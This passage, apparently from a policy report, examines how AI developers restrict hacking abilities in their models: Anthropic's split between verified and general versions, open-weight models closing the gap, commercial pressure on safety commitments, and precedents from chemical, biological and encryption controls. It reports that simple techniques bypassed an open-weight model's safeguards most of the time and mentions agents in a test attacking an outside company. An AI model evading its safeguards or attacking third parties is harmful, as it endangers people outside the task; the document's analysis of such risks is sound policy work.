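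OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, Axios reports. In June, it also limited its new general model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the US government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal", according to Sobhan.

The two companies differ most visibly in how they package their models. Anthropic sells one model under two names, while OpenAI has a cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, alongside its general model, GPT-6 Astra. The separate name doesn't show whether OpenAI trained a separate model or only loosened the restrictions on an existing one. If it did train a separate one, the general model might have less dangerous skill to guard. Anthropic lists GPT-6 Cyber at 61% on CyScenarioBench, the test of whole attacks on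 a simulated network, and Mythos 5.2 at 76.3%. The two companies' models faced different tasks, so the scores don't show which is better.

Vetting has its own weaknesses. A company can check that a security firm exists and has real clients, but it can't easily check how each employee uses the product, and a criminal who steals an approved customer's password gets the same access as the customer. Keeping records of use helps with both problems. Vetting also favours large organisations. A volunteer who maintains a free program used by millions of people may need the product's help more than a bank's security department does, but may find it much harder to prove their credentials.

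### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has kept this arrangement through two updates. It released version 5.1 in both forms on 1 September. Version 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which again describes the two as the same underlying model. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than the June versions.

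The safeguards still barely reduce performance for most customers. On one test of scientific research by AI agents, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. For cybersecurity and protein design, Anthropic publishes scores only for Mythos 5.2, because Fable 5.2 customers wouldn't get those results.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that in most of the company's applications, flagged cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8, while flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. Opus 4.8 is now several models out of date. A false alarm is therefore worse for a programmer than it was in June, because the gap between the model they paid for and the one that answers has grown. Anthropic could close much of the gap by redirecting requests to Opus 5.5, but that model is very good at hacking. A company that relies on redirection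 has to keep a weak model available, and it will be under pressure to replace that model with a better one.

Verified access has also spread to cheaper models. Security teams can now apply to use advanced cyber abilities on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as on the Mythos models. As more of Anthropic's products gain hacking skills, more of them need two sets of permissions.

### How long the separation lasts

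Anthropic's safeguards only protect people from Anthropic's models. An attacker can avoid them altogether once an open-weight model has the same skill.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compared models on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. It found that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The lag in general ability was only about four months in the spring, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

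GLM-5.3 also has weak safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, found that the model could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic benefits from that comparison, but others have found similar weaknesses in the previous version, GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help build exploits. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI.

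GLM-5.3 appeared about five months after Mythos Preview. In April, Beren Millidge had guessed that open-weight models could reach a similar level within a year, which now looks cautious, if anything.

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that another Chinese open-weight model had caught up with Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, which had stronger defences than earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 came out in June and Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so by this measure the separation lasted about five months. AISI thinks the gap between open and closed models has broadly held, because the closed models have also improved since then.

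If the gap does hold, a company can renew the separation with each new model. Vetted defenders would always have the newest abilities, and everyone else would get them roughly half a year later. The delay gives defenders an advantage, but it doesn't limit how dangerous the freely available models become. As those models improve, Anthropic also has less reason to block defenders. By the company's own rule, Fable should be allowed to find any flaw that widely available models can find, and that now includes many more flaws because of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

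The value of half a year depends on what defenders do with it. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's owner writes a fix and users install it, and publishing the fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before the updates reached users, for roughly $1,000 per release.

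## Whether commercial incentives cause the danger

Safeguards on one company's model achieve little once another developer releases the same ability without them, so it matters why so many developers keep building it. A common answer is that the market makes them. The argument has three premises:

1. A leading AI model takes so much capital that only the prospect of large sales can raise it.
2. Buyers pay most for systems that are general-purpose and autonomous.
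3. A company that holds back loses ground to one that doesn't.

If all three are true, companies will keep building capable agents regardless of what their founders prefer, and those agents will keep having the dangerous skills that come with general ability.

### How sales pay for the next model

Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) reports that for 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. That totals as much as $740 billion, up from the roughly $410 billion that Tom's Hardware reports for the four companies in 2025. Some of the money pays for warehouses and other ordinary business, but no university or charity spends close to this much.

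Sales have grown quickly too. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026), reported that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion by July. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had expected it to reach $90 billion by the end of the year.

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to follow because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November. The revenue and cost ratios below come from the Chinese business site Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), and the totals in the last row are calculated from them.

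| | 2023 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $41 million | $4.6 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Computing costs per dollar of revenue | $10.56 | $1.60 | $0.48 |
| Total computing costs | $0.4 billion | $7.3 billion | $7.8 billion |

In 2023 investors paid for nearly all of Anthropic's computing. By 2026 revenue from customers covered all of it, with about half of that revenue left for staff and everything else. Fast-growing sales also attract more investment. Anthropic's initial public offering raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

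The company then commits much of this money years ahead, because computing costs much less under contracts lasting several years than when rented at short notice. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-notice computing between July and September, which was the main reason for its operating loss in the quarter. But under long contracts, the company has to keep paying even if customers leave.

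According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic had signed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments by November, nearly all for computing. It expected to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. Its cash in June and the proceeds of its share sale would together cover less than half of the $451.6 billion, so the company needs to sell much more than it does now.

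Estimates of Anthropic's current annual sales depend on how they are counted. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, explains that Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds twelve months of subscriptions. This gave $81 billion at the end of October. Multiplying September-quarter revenue by four gives about $68 billion. Both figures are below the yearly average of the commitments.

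Some of the capital also comes from companies that want Anthropic as a customer. Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in it and sell it computing power, so part of what they invest returns to them as cloud spending. Ehsan notes that this makes it hard to tell how much of the demand would exist without the investment.

The premise about capital is therefore mostly right for companies at the frontier, though AI sales aren't their only source of money. Alphabet and Meta can draw on advertising profits, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built its early models with money from a hedge fund. The premise is much weaker for companies behind the frontier. Distillation and published research let them reach a similar level later for far less money, so a shortage of capital would delay dangerous models more than it would prevent them.

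### What buyers pay for

Businesses provide roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. The analyst also describes customers who give agents more steps to complete, which uses more tokens per task. Huxiu reports that about 83% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from charges based on use. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier.

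Charging by use gives the seller a strong reason to want long, unsupervised jobs. Suppose a customer asks Fable 5.2 a question of 1,000 tokens and gets an answer of 500. At $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, that brings in about 3 cents. Suppose another customer has an agent work on a large program overnight, and it reads 50 million tokens and writes 2 million. Before any discounts, that brings in $480, or about 17,000 times as much. (The token counts are invented.)

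Generality helps for a similar reason. A company that already uses a model for code can try it on contracts the next day without buying anything new.

The premise about buyers fits the accounts, but it is not enough to support the argument. Customers are paying for finished work, and hardly any are paying for the ability to take over a stranger's browser. Fable 5's safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, so most customers lost little when Anthropic blocked that ability. Their spending rewards the general skill that produces the dangerous one, but they are fairly indifferent to whether the dangerous one remains available.

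Customers do care when safeguards inconvenience them. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% between the June and September quarters, which would be fast for almost any other company but was a slowdown for Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company struggled relative to OpenAI and others. Likely reasons include customers' dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and problems over Fable's data retention, the records Anthropic keeps to catch misuse.

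Those three Opus models are the ones whose hacking skill Anthropic tried to limit or chose not to train. Nothing shows that this made them unpopular. Opus 5 did very well on coding tests, and Mowshowitz mentions other possible explanations, including a strong new model from OpenAI and a seasonal dip. The retention rule is a better example of a safety measure that reduced sales, because some businesses can't let a supplier keep their data.

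### Promises that changed under competition

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, used to contain a firm promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safety and security measures kept the risk acceptably low (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve companies' policies.

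Version 3.0 replaced that promise in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, calls it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits to meeting the industry-wide standard if others don't.

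Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and stronger models were available before such studies could finish. Second, governments had been slow to act. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements by itself. On this point Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

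Competition explains only part of this, since a company with no rivals would have found the biology tests just as ambiguous. But that company could have waited for better tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is more direct about competition, and attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this had not yet happened, which means Anthropic gave up the firm promise because it expected competitive pressure.

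Mowshowitz was less forgiving, charging in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on arguments that it finds reasonable itself.

What remains may soon face a test. Rijo reports that in November Anthropic warned investors that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Roughly, this means that Anthropic sees or expects AI capabilities advancing twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and that the automation of research is plausibly a large part of the reason. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations:

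- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither binding promise applies when a close rival's safeguards are poor or unknown, which is the situation that worries people about competition. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in that case.

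The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar escape clause. The company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly what it is doing, and judge that relaxing the requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

OpenAI's ownership has changed even more than its safety policy, mainly because it needed capital. It began in 2015 as a non-profit so that it would not have to make money for investors. In 2019 it set up a company that could pay investors a limited return, explaining that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. In December 2024 it argued that it again needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors on this scale wanted ordinary shares. The following spring, the Japanese investor SoftBank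 reserved the right to cut a planned investment from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

OpenAI completed the change that October and became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The original non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the board. After discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI had dropped an earlier plan that would have given the non-profit less control. Public officials can evidently limit what investors get, although they didn't stop the conversion.

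### How much a company loses by holding back

These cases show that companies fear losing ground, but not that they would lose it. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for two months in 2026, withheld hacking tasks from two Opus models, and refused some military uses of its products. Its annualised revenue still rose from more than $20 billion in March to $81 billion at the end of October. A company with excellent products can apparently be quite cautious and still grow.

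Open-weight models are only about half a year behind the best closed ones, so a company that stopped improving its models for that long would be trying to sell something not much better than what anyone could download. It would also still have to make the payments due on its computing contracts. The premise about holding back therefore seems close to true for large sacrifices, though it seems false for small ones.

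Anthropic's plans suggest that it shares this view. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as a bet on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down alone, whatever it thinks the industry should do together.

### Other kinds of owners

If the market were the whole cause, a developer without customers should build something safer. A few such developers exist, or nearly do.

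Only governments have enough money to match the largest companies. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research. The mission was not meant to replace commercial developers, and that December the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The programme therefore depends on companies whose incentives are in question.

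A government that built its own models would also have its own reasons to want dangerous ones. States wrote sophisticated attack software without any customer demand for it, long before anyone could buy an AI model that did so. Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. The US National Security Agency developed an attack on Windows called EternalBlue. After someone leaked it in 2017, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, ransomware that disrupted British hospitals.

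Governments don't always want more restrictions than companies do. The Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic in 2026 because the company would not allow every lawful use of its models. Public ownership could still help in one respect, since a government doesn't need to sell its model to millions of people. It might build the same capability and let far fewer people use it.

Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to build something different, a "Scientist AI" without goals of its own. It started in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent that much about every 13 hours on short-term computing alone. LawZero doesn't need to match that spending to do useful research or to build a guard for other people's agents, but it can't take customers away from the leading companies on such a budget.

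Non-profit status also guarantees little by itself, as OpenAI's history shows. The two organisations differ most in what they set out to build. OpenAI wanted to build the most capable general systems, so it needed capital, and its investors attached conditions.

Safe Superintelligence is the most direct attempt to separate AI development from commercial incentives. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised to work only on a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and to protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. By April 2025 they had raised about $3 billion without selling anything. Their fundraising counts against the premise about capital. However, investors presumably expect to profit eventually, and $3 billion is less than Anthropic spent on short-term computing in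 a single quarter.

Sutskever answered that objection in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He said that rivals spend much of their computing on serving customers and building products, so the gap in research is smaller than the gap in funding. But he also said that the plan to go straight to superintelligence might change, because progress could take a long time and people would learn a lot from seeing powerful AI in the world. If the company does start selling models before then, it will face many of the pressures that its founders wanted to avoid.

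Safe Superintelligence has no products to defend, yet it still aims to build a more powerful technology than anything on sale. Even without those commercial pressures, ambition, curiosity and the fear that somebody worse will get there first can all drive a developer.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, while the founders hold 50.1% of the vote on other shareholder matters. Outside investors therefore can't simply vote for a faster or riskier strategy. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust will act as a safety body and points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Either way, if Anthropic races, it does so because its leaders think it should or because it needs the money, and a different voting system wouldn't change either reason.

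### What the market does for safety

Some commercial incentives push towards safety. A bank won't keep using an agent that deletes its records, so sellers have a reason to make their models reliable. Customers also pay directly for security products such as Claude Security. Revenue funds research that might not happen otherwise. Anthropic helped to develop GRAM, the training method with removable parts, and company staff created many of the tests of hacking skill that outsiders rely on. Anthropic reports that its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons were feasible at a reasonable cost to the business.

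Customers pay to avoid harm to themselves, but AI can also harm outsiders. Hugging Face, for example, was not the customer in the test that led OpenAI's agents to attack it. When harm falls on outsiders, which economists call an externality, a dangerous decision can be profitable even for a company with no competitors.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn $20 billion by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. (These numbers are invented.) The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, and the release looks profitable. The expected damage to everyone is $100 billion, five times what the company would earn. Insurance would normally help, because insurers charge more for riskier releases. But Anthropic has warned that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI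 incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

The same prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and they still bought a record amount of stock. That isn't necessarily irrational, because a shareholder who sells doesn't stop the technology, and in a catastrophe a fall in the share price would matter little compared with the other harm.

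Companies' most ambitious defence is that careful developers have to be at the frontier to influence it. Anthropic calls the hoped-for result a "race to the top", and some evidence supports it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks from leading developers. A company that had never built a leading model would probably have had less influence.

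Critics answer that a careful company at the frontier is also one more competitor, and that its founders helped start the race they now describe as unavoidable. Dario Amodei led much of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI before founding Anthropic. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that Amodei wanted OpenAI to enlarge its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that it would have time to make them safe. GPT-3 instead led researchers at Google and Meta to ask for more computing power for their own models. Hao argues that no other company was ready to spend so heavily on this approach before ChatGPT succeeded.

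Nobody can know what would have happened otherwise, but Google had invented the underlying design and had plenty of money, so it might have reached the same point a little later. The criticism is still persuasive about 2020, when a few people's choices could have mattered a great deal, but less so about 2026, when several companies are close together and would keep racing if one left.

The critics have a stronger point about influence. Other developers followed Anthropic when it promised to stop if its safeguards fell short, but it has since replaced that promise with one that depends on what other developers do. The new laws mostly require companies to publish and follow a framework, so a company with a weaker framework can still comply. Anthropic's remaining promise to delay would test the argument if it ever gained a clear lead over its rivals, but to gain that lead it would have to develop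 AI faster than they do.

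## How the chemical, biological and software industries separated permitted from forbidden work

Chemical companies compete hard too, but they let international inspectors into their factories to look for nerve agents. Biotechnology companies face no such inspections, and in the 1990s American software companies helped defeat their government's main attempt to restrict their exports. In all three industries, the dangerous work used much the same knowledge as the profitable work, so their histories suggest what outside rules need in order to separate the two.

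### Two measures of dual use

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, compares 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from firearms to cyber weapons, to find out why states agreed to limit some and not others. It rates each technology on two measures.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. Heavy guns and armour distinguish a battleship from a cargo ship, but many military drones look like commercial ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Long-range rockets have only a few uses, while ships and aircraft have hundreds.

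Both measures affect inspections. If the two uses look alike, satellite photographs aren't enough, and inspectors have to go inside. If the technology is widespread, those inspectors also learn about weapons the treaty doesn't cover and about companies' trade secrets. When both are true, any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating reveals more than governments will accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone".

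Spacecraft became harder to control by treaty as their military and civilian uses became harder to separate. In the 1960s, American intelligence could tell Soviet scientific satellites from military ones, and in 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit. By the late 1970s, armies and businesses both relied on satellites, and a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Reagan administration told Congress that the information disclosed by inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

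Of the five technologies that Vaynman and Volpe place in the dead zone, only biology has a treaty. Five cases are few, and the researchers rated them knowing how the negotiations had ended. One of the five is motor vehicles, which they list as having no agreements, though governments had no obvious reason to want one. But the mechanism is plausible, and it also applies to a regulator who has to check a company. Vaynman and Volpe did not rate AI, but they predict that it will fall in the dead zone.

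### Chemicals

In 1914 German companies made almost 90% of the world's synthetic dyes. When the war began, an export ban and then the British blockade cut them off from most of their customers, and they looked for other uses for their idle plants. According to BASF's *Toxic Gas Production During World War I*, the company had made phosgene, a poisonous gas used to make dyes, since the turn of the century. BASF became the army's main supplier of both phosgene and chlorine, the gas that German troops released near Ypres in April 1915.

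Fertiliser works were just as easy to convert. Bastias Saavedra (2014) explains in *Nitrate* that nitrates were the most important source of both fertiliser and explosives before the war. Most of them came from Chile. BASF had learned to make ammonia, which could replace them, to help feed a growing population. BASF's company history page *1914* describes how its Oppau works instead turned the ammonia into nitric acid for the explosives industry.

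No treaty could ban every chemical that can be used in weapons without closing much of industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, therefore defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. It treats every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The type and quantity must also fit the permitted purpose. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, calls this rule the principle of consistency. For example, a laboratory can plausibly say that it is testing an antidote if it holds a gram of nerve agent, but not if it holds a tonne.

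This definition covers unlisted poisons. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin. Chemists had studied it as a painkiller but gave up because a safe dose was too hard to control. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) explains that any toxic chemical, whether from an animal or a laboratory, becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses its toxicity to kill or harm people.

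Inspectors can't work out where to look from a definition by purpose alone, so the treaty also sorts chemicals into three schedules. The UK government (2016) describes these as roughly based on commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 contains those that industry makes in large amounts.

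Phosgene comes first in Schedule 3, as NACWC's *Threshold List of Chemicals under Schedule-3*, from India's national authority for the treaty, shows. Manufacturers now use it mostly to make plastics and foams. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out what happens as a phosgene plant grows:

| Phosgene made in a year | What the treaty requires |
|---|---|
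| 20 tonnes | The country includes it in its national total but doesn't have to declare the plant |
| 150 tonnes | The country declares the plant's owner, location, approximate output and purpose |
| 5,000 tonnes | The same declaration, and inspectors may visit |

The inspectors choose sites partly at random, give at least five days' notice and normally stay for no more than 24 hours. They check the declaration and look for Schedule 1 chemicals, since a plant that makes phosgene could also be making these more dangerous chemicals. They may examine storage tanks, pipes and waste and take samples, but must agree with the host country on how much of the rest of the site they see. If the company exports phosgene to a country outside the treaty, that country has to certify who will use it and for what, and promise not to pass it on.

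Several of these limits protect business. Vaynman and Volpe report that chemical companies pressed for restrictions on inspections to guard their trade secrets. The treaty also caps yearly inspections of a country's Schedule 3 plants and its plants for unlisted chemicals at three plus 5% of the sites it has declared, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites can receive at most eight visits a year, and a country with 1,000 can receive at most 20, or one for every 50 sites.

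In 2025 OPCW inspectors made 200 visits in 39 countries, and only ten were to Schedule 3 plants. They made 130 visits to plants that produce unlisted chemicals, because such plants can often switch products. The OPCW planned 210 visits for 2026 but warned that travel costs and poor security might make that impossible.

Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention cover only sites that countries declare. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and OPCW has since raised 26 issues with its declarations, of which only seven are resolved. More than 100 sites may have been part of the former government's weapons programme. Chlorine isn't on any of the treaty's schedules of controlled chemicals because industry uses it so widely, although OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* notes its recent use as a weapon. The treaty keeps the ordinary chemical industry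 apart from weapons fairly well, but it has not stopped a government willing to lie in its declarations.

Permitted and forbidden work can be separated in chemistry because an army needs tonnes of material and factories to make it. Inspectors can count the factories and infer something about a chemical's purpose from its type and quantity. They could also count the enormous data centres where the leading AI models are trained. But they would see the same chips whether a model was being trained to patch browsers or to break into them, and the finished weights would fit on a few portable drives.

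AI also has no equivalent of a suspicious quantity, because a security firm testing a bank may send a model far more hacking requests than a gang does. The nearest equivalent to the treaty's paperwork is verified access. Like the certificate for phosgene exports, it depends on who the customer is and what they promise.

### Biology

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, also separates permitted from forbidden work by purpose. Countries may keep dangerous germs and toxins only in types and amounts justified by medicine, protection or other peaceful work, but the treaty has no inspectors to check that they comply.

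The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work was done at Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that developed vaccines and medicines. It employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, and its scientists worked on anthrax, smallpox, plague and Marburg virus.

In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from a nearby military laboratory, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave them no right to inspect it. They could have complained to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the weapons programme in 1992, and outside scientists could then visit the city. They found that most victims had lived or worked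 in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

Other governments therefore suspected a violation for more than a decade but could not confirm it. The secrecy also protected the programme, which kept growing after the accident.

Inspections might not have caught a smaller programme. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and the operators can start from a single vial and sterilise the tank afterwards. Negotiators spent six years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of biotechnology companies and American defence research. These two problems define the dead zone. But dozens of sites and a workforce the size of Biopreparat's would have been much harder to explain to inspectors, so even a weak system would probably have made the Soviet programme smaller or more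 expensive to hide.

Vaynman and Volpe give modern biology and chemistry the same ratings. In both, peaceful and military uses are hard to tell apart, and weapons are a niche military use while civilian use is widespread. Yet they put biology in the dead zone and chemistry outside it. Their two measures, at least when each is only "high" or "low", can't explain why chemistry has inspectors and biology doesn't. The amount of material needed is a better explanation, because a chemical weapons programme has to make its poison by the tonne, while germs multiply by themselves.

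Biologists have also separated permitted from forbidden work by agreeing to stop some of it. In 1974 a group of American researchers asked their colleagues to pause certain kinds of genetic engineering. Soviet weapons scientists carried on during the pause. The next year, a conference at Asilomar in California sorted experiments by hazard and set safety precautions for each kind. From 2014 to 2017 the US government paused funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. The funding pause had influence because academic biologists depend on public grants. The leading AI companies pay for their own research, so a government can't slow them down by withholding grants.

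AI is closer to biology than to chemistry on verification. When Anthropic says that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on hacking, outsiders have to take its word for it, much as other governments had to take the Soviet Union's word about its biological research. But an AI company's employees can leave and talk to journalists more freely than Soviet scientists could. AI is harder to control than biology in one way, because a copied model works immediately, whereas using a stolen vial takes a laboratory and the skill to grow what is in it.

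### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Vaynman and Volpe leave it out of their comparison because it supports armed forces without being a weapon itself. The US government, however, classified encryption as a munition from the 1950s, so exporters needed the same kind of licence as arms dealers.

Restrictions on encryption worked while its main users were soldiers, diplomats and a few banks. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key, and by the 1990s online shops needed this capability for every card payment.

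The government tried two compromises, the first of which was to let companies export software with weaker encryption. In the early 1990s it readily approved mass-market software for export only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter, while Americans could buy 128-bit versions. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so the domestic version had 2⁸⁸ times as many possible keys, or about 3 × 10²⁶, and foreign customers could see that they were buying a worse product. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message from the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using about 120 ordinary computers.

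The other compromise was the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993. The chip provided strong encryption for calls, but the government held a copy of each key and could use it with legal authority. Civil liberties groups and technology companies objected, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access. The administration abandoned the chip in 1996.

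The State Department allowed the export of a textbook containing encryption code but refused a licence to export the same code on a floppy disk. When Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it, officials told him he would have to register as an arms dealer. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment.

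Bernstein's case never produced a final ruling, though people often credit it with ending the controls. An appeals panel agreed with Bernstein in 1999, but the court withdrew the decision so that more judges could hear the case. Before they did, in January 2000, the government removed most restrictions on retail and open-source encryption. Later that year, a different appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment covers source code.

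The courts added pressure to loosen export controls on encryption, but commerce was probably more important. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999, so the controls were mainly sending customers to foreign companies. As more businesses went online, weak security could also do more harm. Software continued to support the weakened encryption after the policy ended, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade keys.

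Encryption had none of the features that help chemical inspectors. There was no material to weigh, anyone with a computer could produce encryption software, and a bank's encrypted messages looked the same as a spy's. Models with open weights spread as easily as that software did. However, a student could write the encryption program Snuffle alone, while far fewer people can create a leading model than can copy one.

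Banks bought encryption for its strength and needed it to be as strong as spies did. But most of an AI company's customers have no use for a model that builds exploits, so restricting that skill would meet less commercial resistance than the limit on encryption key length did, as long as the restriction didn't make the model worse at ordinary work.

### Intrusion software

Once strong encryption was common, police and intelligence agencies had more reason to read messages by breaking into phones and computers. Companies such as Gamma Group and Hacking Team sold them the tools. In 2012 researchers found such tools aimed at activists in Bahrain and elsewhere. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, added "intrusion software" to their control list.

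The members defined intrusion software by what it does. Roughly, it evades a computer's monitoring or defeats its protections, and either takes or changes data or makes a program follow outside instructions. The members controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

Security researchers objected that this covered much of their ordinary work. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's product. To prove the flaw is serious, the researcher writes an exploit and sends it to the company with an explanation of how it works. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software, so the researcher might need a government licence to warn the company. A business with security staff in five countries might need licences for them to share such explanations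 with each other.

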